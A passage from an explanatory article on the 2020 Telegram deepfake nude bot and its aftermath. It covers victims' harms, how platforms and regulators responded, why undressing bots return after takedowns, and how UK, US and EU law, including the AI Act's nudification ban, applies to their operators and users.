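Later cases contradict P's prediction that nobody would use such images for blackmail. *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* (2026), by Tom Jarvis, an investigator at the non-profit research organisation Centre for Information Resilience, describes one from the Spanish town of Almendralejo. In 2023, fake sexual images of more than 20 schoolgirls, made with AI from the girls' social media photos, spread there over WhatsApp. Several girls needed psychological help, and some faced blackmail.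 A youth court later convicted 15 minors. The software was newer than the 2020 bot's and may have been more convincing, so the case does not show how often people used P's images for blackmail.

Fake nude images can also cause harms other than extortion. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a woman, Julie, who began to have intrusive thoughts after someone targeted her with many fake nude photos. UNN's *Каждый 15-й взрослый столкнулся с абьюзом на основе ИИ-изображений* (2026) reported on a survey of more than 7,200 adults, in which 7% said they had experienced abuse involving AI-made intimate images. Of those people, 87% said it had affected them.

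### What the platforms and the Italian authority did

According to Input, Sensity first reported the bot to Telegram at the beginning of 2020. By October the researchers had given the sensitive data from their investigation to Telegram, VK and law enforcement agencies, including the FBI. Neither platform had responded to Ajder and colleagues when they published, and Patrini told MIT Technology Review that he had not seen "any tangible effect" on the bot's communities. WIRED reported that Sensity published partly to pressure the services hosting the material to remove it.

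Telegram did not answer the BBC, The Verge or MIT Technology Review either. VK told journalists that it did not tolerate such content or links and blocked communities that distributed them, and it promised MIT Technology Review an additional check. Sensity had just found more than 380 pages of this kind on VK, so any blocking the company already did had missed a lot. VK did not say how many pages it removed afterwards.

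The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, announced an investigation within the week, on Friday 23 October, saying that the program's ease of use made anyone with a photo online a potential victim. The Verge's *Italian authorities are investigating deepfake bots on Telegram* reported that the authority planned to ask Telegram for information to check whether it complied with data protection rules. In an update to his summary of the report, Patrini wrote that the authority would also consider measures to limit the spread of illegal deepfake software.

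The authority's later publications on the subject are warnings to the public. Its leaflet *Deepfake* (2021) explained that a "deepnude" could show unsuspecting people naked or in pornographic settings. In December 2025 the authority formally warned users of deepfake services that processing another person's voice or image without a legal basis, and without informing that person, would probably break EU data protection law and could lead to penalties. The warning was published in the official gazette as *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2026). It does not mention Telegram or the 2020 inquiry, so it does not show whether the inquiry led to any action against the company.

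EU data protection law exempts an individual's purely personal or domestic activity. A man who made a fake nude and kept it to himself could try to rely on that exemption, but someone running a bot as a business could not.

By November 2020, according to Input, Apple had blocked the bot on iOS for violating App Store guidelines, but it still worked on Android and in Telegram's Mac app. Input also wrote that Telegram had reportedly blocked direct access to the bot, displaying a message that it could not be shown. Both accounts may describe the same measure, since Apple controls which apps its store offers and Telegram controls what its own app displays. Ajder and colleagues had already noted that iOS users needed to change a safety setting to reach the bot, so the restriction was not entirely new.

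Patrini told WIRED that the groups advertising the bot had gone mostly silent and that its owner had wiped a public gallery of fake nudes. Publicity may have caused both changes, since they followed the report and P had told the BBC that he would remove the images. But wiping the gallery would not have deleted copies that members had saved, and people could have kept using the bot in private chats.

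### Whether exposure and removal work

Russia's official ban on Telegram, which lasted until 2020, was a much broader restriction than Apple's, but the bot launched and grew while it was in force. Most voters in the bot's location poll came from Russia or other former Soviet countries, and its creator posted advice on how to get round the block.

Removing a bot from Telegram cuts off access more directly, and publicity can lead to removal. When WIRED asked Telegram in 2024 about the bots it had found, they disappeared from the app, but some of their makers promised replacements. 404 Media's *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos* described a bot that made sexual videos of real people and had more than 150,000 monthly users. Telegram asked the reporter for the bot's name and removed it only after the article appeared. In a statement that the Business & Human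 Rights Resource Centre reproduced, the company said that its moderators "proactively monitor public parts of the platform", but this monitoring had not led to the bot's removal.

Groups and channels can return as quickly as bots. Telegram shut down some of the Italian and Spanish groups that AI Forensics studied for *Harassment as Infrastructure* (2026), but groups with the same names opened a few hours later (Desmarais, *Telegram hosts vast organised abuse networks in Spain and Italy, report finds*, 2026). Telegram replied that these groups had to rely on other platforms to grow, and said this showed that its own search and lack of promotion algorithms kept them from spreading.

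Telegram's published removal figures cannot settle the dispute. Its safety page lists 24,954,438 groups and channels blocked so far in 2026, with separate figures for child sexual abuse material and terrorism but none for deepfakes or undressing bots. The total also doesn't measure what remains on the platform. If Telegram closes a group five times and its members reopen it each time, the total rises by five even though the group still exists.

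Jarvis's review, published for the Centre for Information Resilience, is the most detailed account of why bots return. During two weeks in June 2026, the centre examined undressing bots' menus, payment prompts, public galleries and channels, and the web pages they linked to. It also read older posts to find traces of bots that had since disappeared. No one had to upload photos of people who had not consented or generate abusive images for the review.

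Jarvis concludes that the bot a user sees is often only an interface. The program that controls it, the payment system and the image software usually run elsewhere, so an operator who loses the Telegram account may still have everything needed to open another. Referral schemes reward users for advertising the service, and these users' posts can bring customers to a replacement bot. Some bots also directed users to permanent websites, some of which appeared to send visitors to a new bot when the old one was unavailable.

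The 2020 bot had a simpler version of this arrangement, with referral payments, a VK page and a website. If Telegram had removed the bot that October, the operator could still have told customers where to find a new one.

Jarvis does not say how many bots the centre reviewed or how it chose them, so the findings cannot be used to estimate what share of bots have backups. He describes the findings as a map of recurring behaviour, and considers it plausible but unproven that many bots resell one supplier's image service. Many bots had numbered names, which he takes as a sign that earlier ones in the series had been removed. That is likely, but an operator could also run several numbered bots at once. Most importantly, the centre did not measure how many customers followed an operator from a removed bot to its replacement. If half of them gave up, removals would do considerable good even though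 the business survived.

Jarvis writes that removing individual bots is necessary and can reduce immediate access, but he recommends acting on the surrounding business at the same time. Payments are one place to start, because Telegram requires bots to sell digital goods through Stars, its in-app currency. Some bots also take cryptocurrency or use outside payment pages, so cutting off Stars would not stop every sale. Coordination also matters, because many of the linked websites were blocked in the UK while their bots stayed available. In every case the centre tested, a virtual private network, which routes a connection through another country, got round the website block.

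Search results can also remain after a website is taken down. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity images and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, they found search results pointing to domains that had been taken down, for example after a seizure by the authorities. They recommend that search engines automatically drop every result for a seized domain.

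Removals had not ended the trade by 2026, when investigators were still finding dozens of bots (Indicator and Martinsen, 2026, *Advarer mod nøgenbilleder på Telegram*). No one knows how large the trade would have been without removals.

### What the law covers

Patrini told the BBC in 2020 that many of these services did not bother to hide "because they are not strictly outlawed". This was largely true in the UK for images of adults. Jo-Ann Pattinson and Subhajit Basu, academics at the University of Leeds, explained why in an article that the media law site Inforrm republished.

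The Protection of Children Act 1978 already prohibited making or distributing an indecent fake photograph of a child, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 prohibited possessing one. These laws applied to a user who uploaded a girl's photo, but Pattinson and Basu doubted that international child-protection law made the bot itself unlawful.

Making a fake nude of an adult without consent was not in itself an offence. The 2015 law against revenge porn covered private sexual images, but not an ordinary photo altered to look sexual. A man could therefore send a fake nude of a woman to her colleagues, intending to distress her, without breaking that law. Prosecutors could use communications law instead, but according to Pattinson and Basu they would have had to show that the image was grossly offensive and that the sender had a hostile motive. Someone who had sent it as a joke would probably have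 escaped conviction.

Legal protection in the United States varied by state. Virginia had made distributing such deepfakes a crime, and ASIS International noted that at the start of 2020 only California explicitly allowed victims to seek damages from a deepfake's creator.

Parliament closed much of the gap in British law with two acts. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share intimate images without consent, including images that only appear to show the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended the law to images that are never shared. Jarvis notes that it is now a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The ban on requests matters for bots because a user could otherwise argue that he had only sent a photo and the operator's software had created the image.

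The creation offence therefore applies more clearly to users than to operators. An operator's server makes the image automatically, so prosecutors might struggle to prove that he intended to create an image of a particular woman. In December 2025 the British government announced a separate offence of creating or supplying nudification tools, which fits someone like P much better. Under either offence, the police would have to identify an anonymous operator who may live abroad. Most of the 2020 bot's users also appear to have been outside the UK.

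Telegram's duties in the UK come from a different part of the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that people will use them for certain crimes. In April 2026 the regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into whether Telegram was doing enough to stop users from sharing child sexual abuse material. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the service. The investigation could cover fake nudes of children but not those of adults. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted rules in the UK and the US require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours.

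The EU ban targets nudification tools and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The AI Act applies to companies and individuals who supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so the ban should cover the operator of a bot offered to people there. It is less effective against the bot's ordinary users, who have to be dealt with under national criminal law, because the Act generally imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The ban probably does not cover Telegram when it only hosts a bot whose image software runs on someone else's servers.

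Shultz and colleagues want the ban to extend to "gateway" sites, which show a named person's biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing tool. They found such pages for 22 members of the European Parliament, and found manipulated images online of eight members, all women. Gateway sites do not supply an AI system themselves, but they lead visitors to one and suggest a target.

The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, is the more relevant European law for Telegram. Shultz and colleagues criticise it for relying on victims to find and report the images, and for setting no fixed deadline for removal. The Act's strictest duties, including assessing the risks a service creates, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Telegram said in February 2026 that it had "significantly fewer". AI Forensics has called on the European Commission to designate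 Telegram as a very large platform, which would subject it to those duties.
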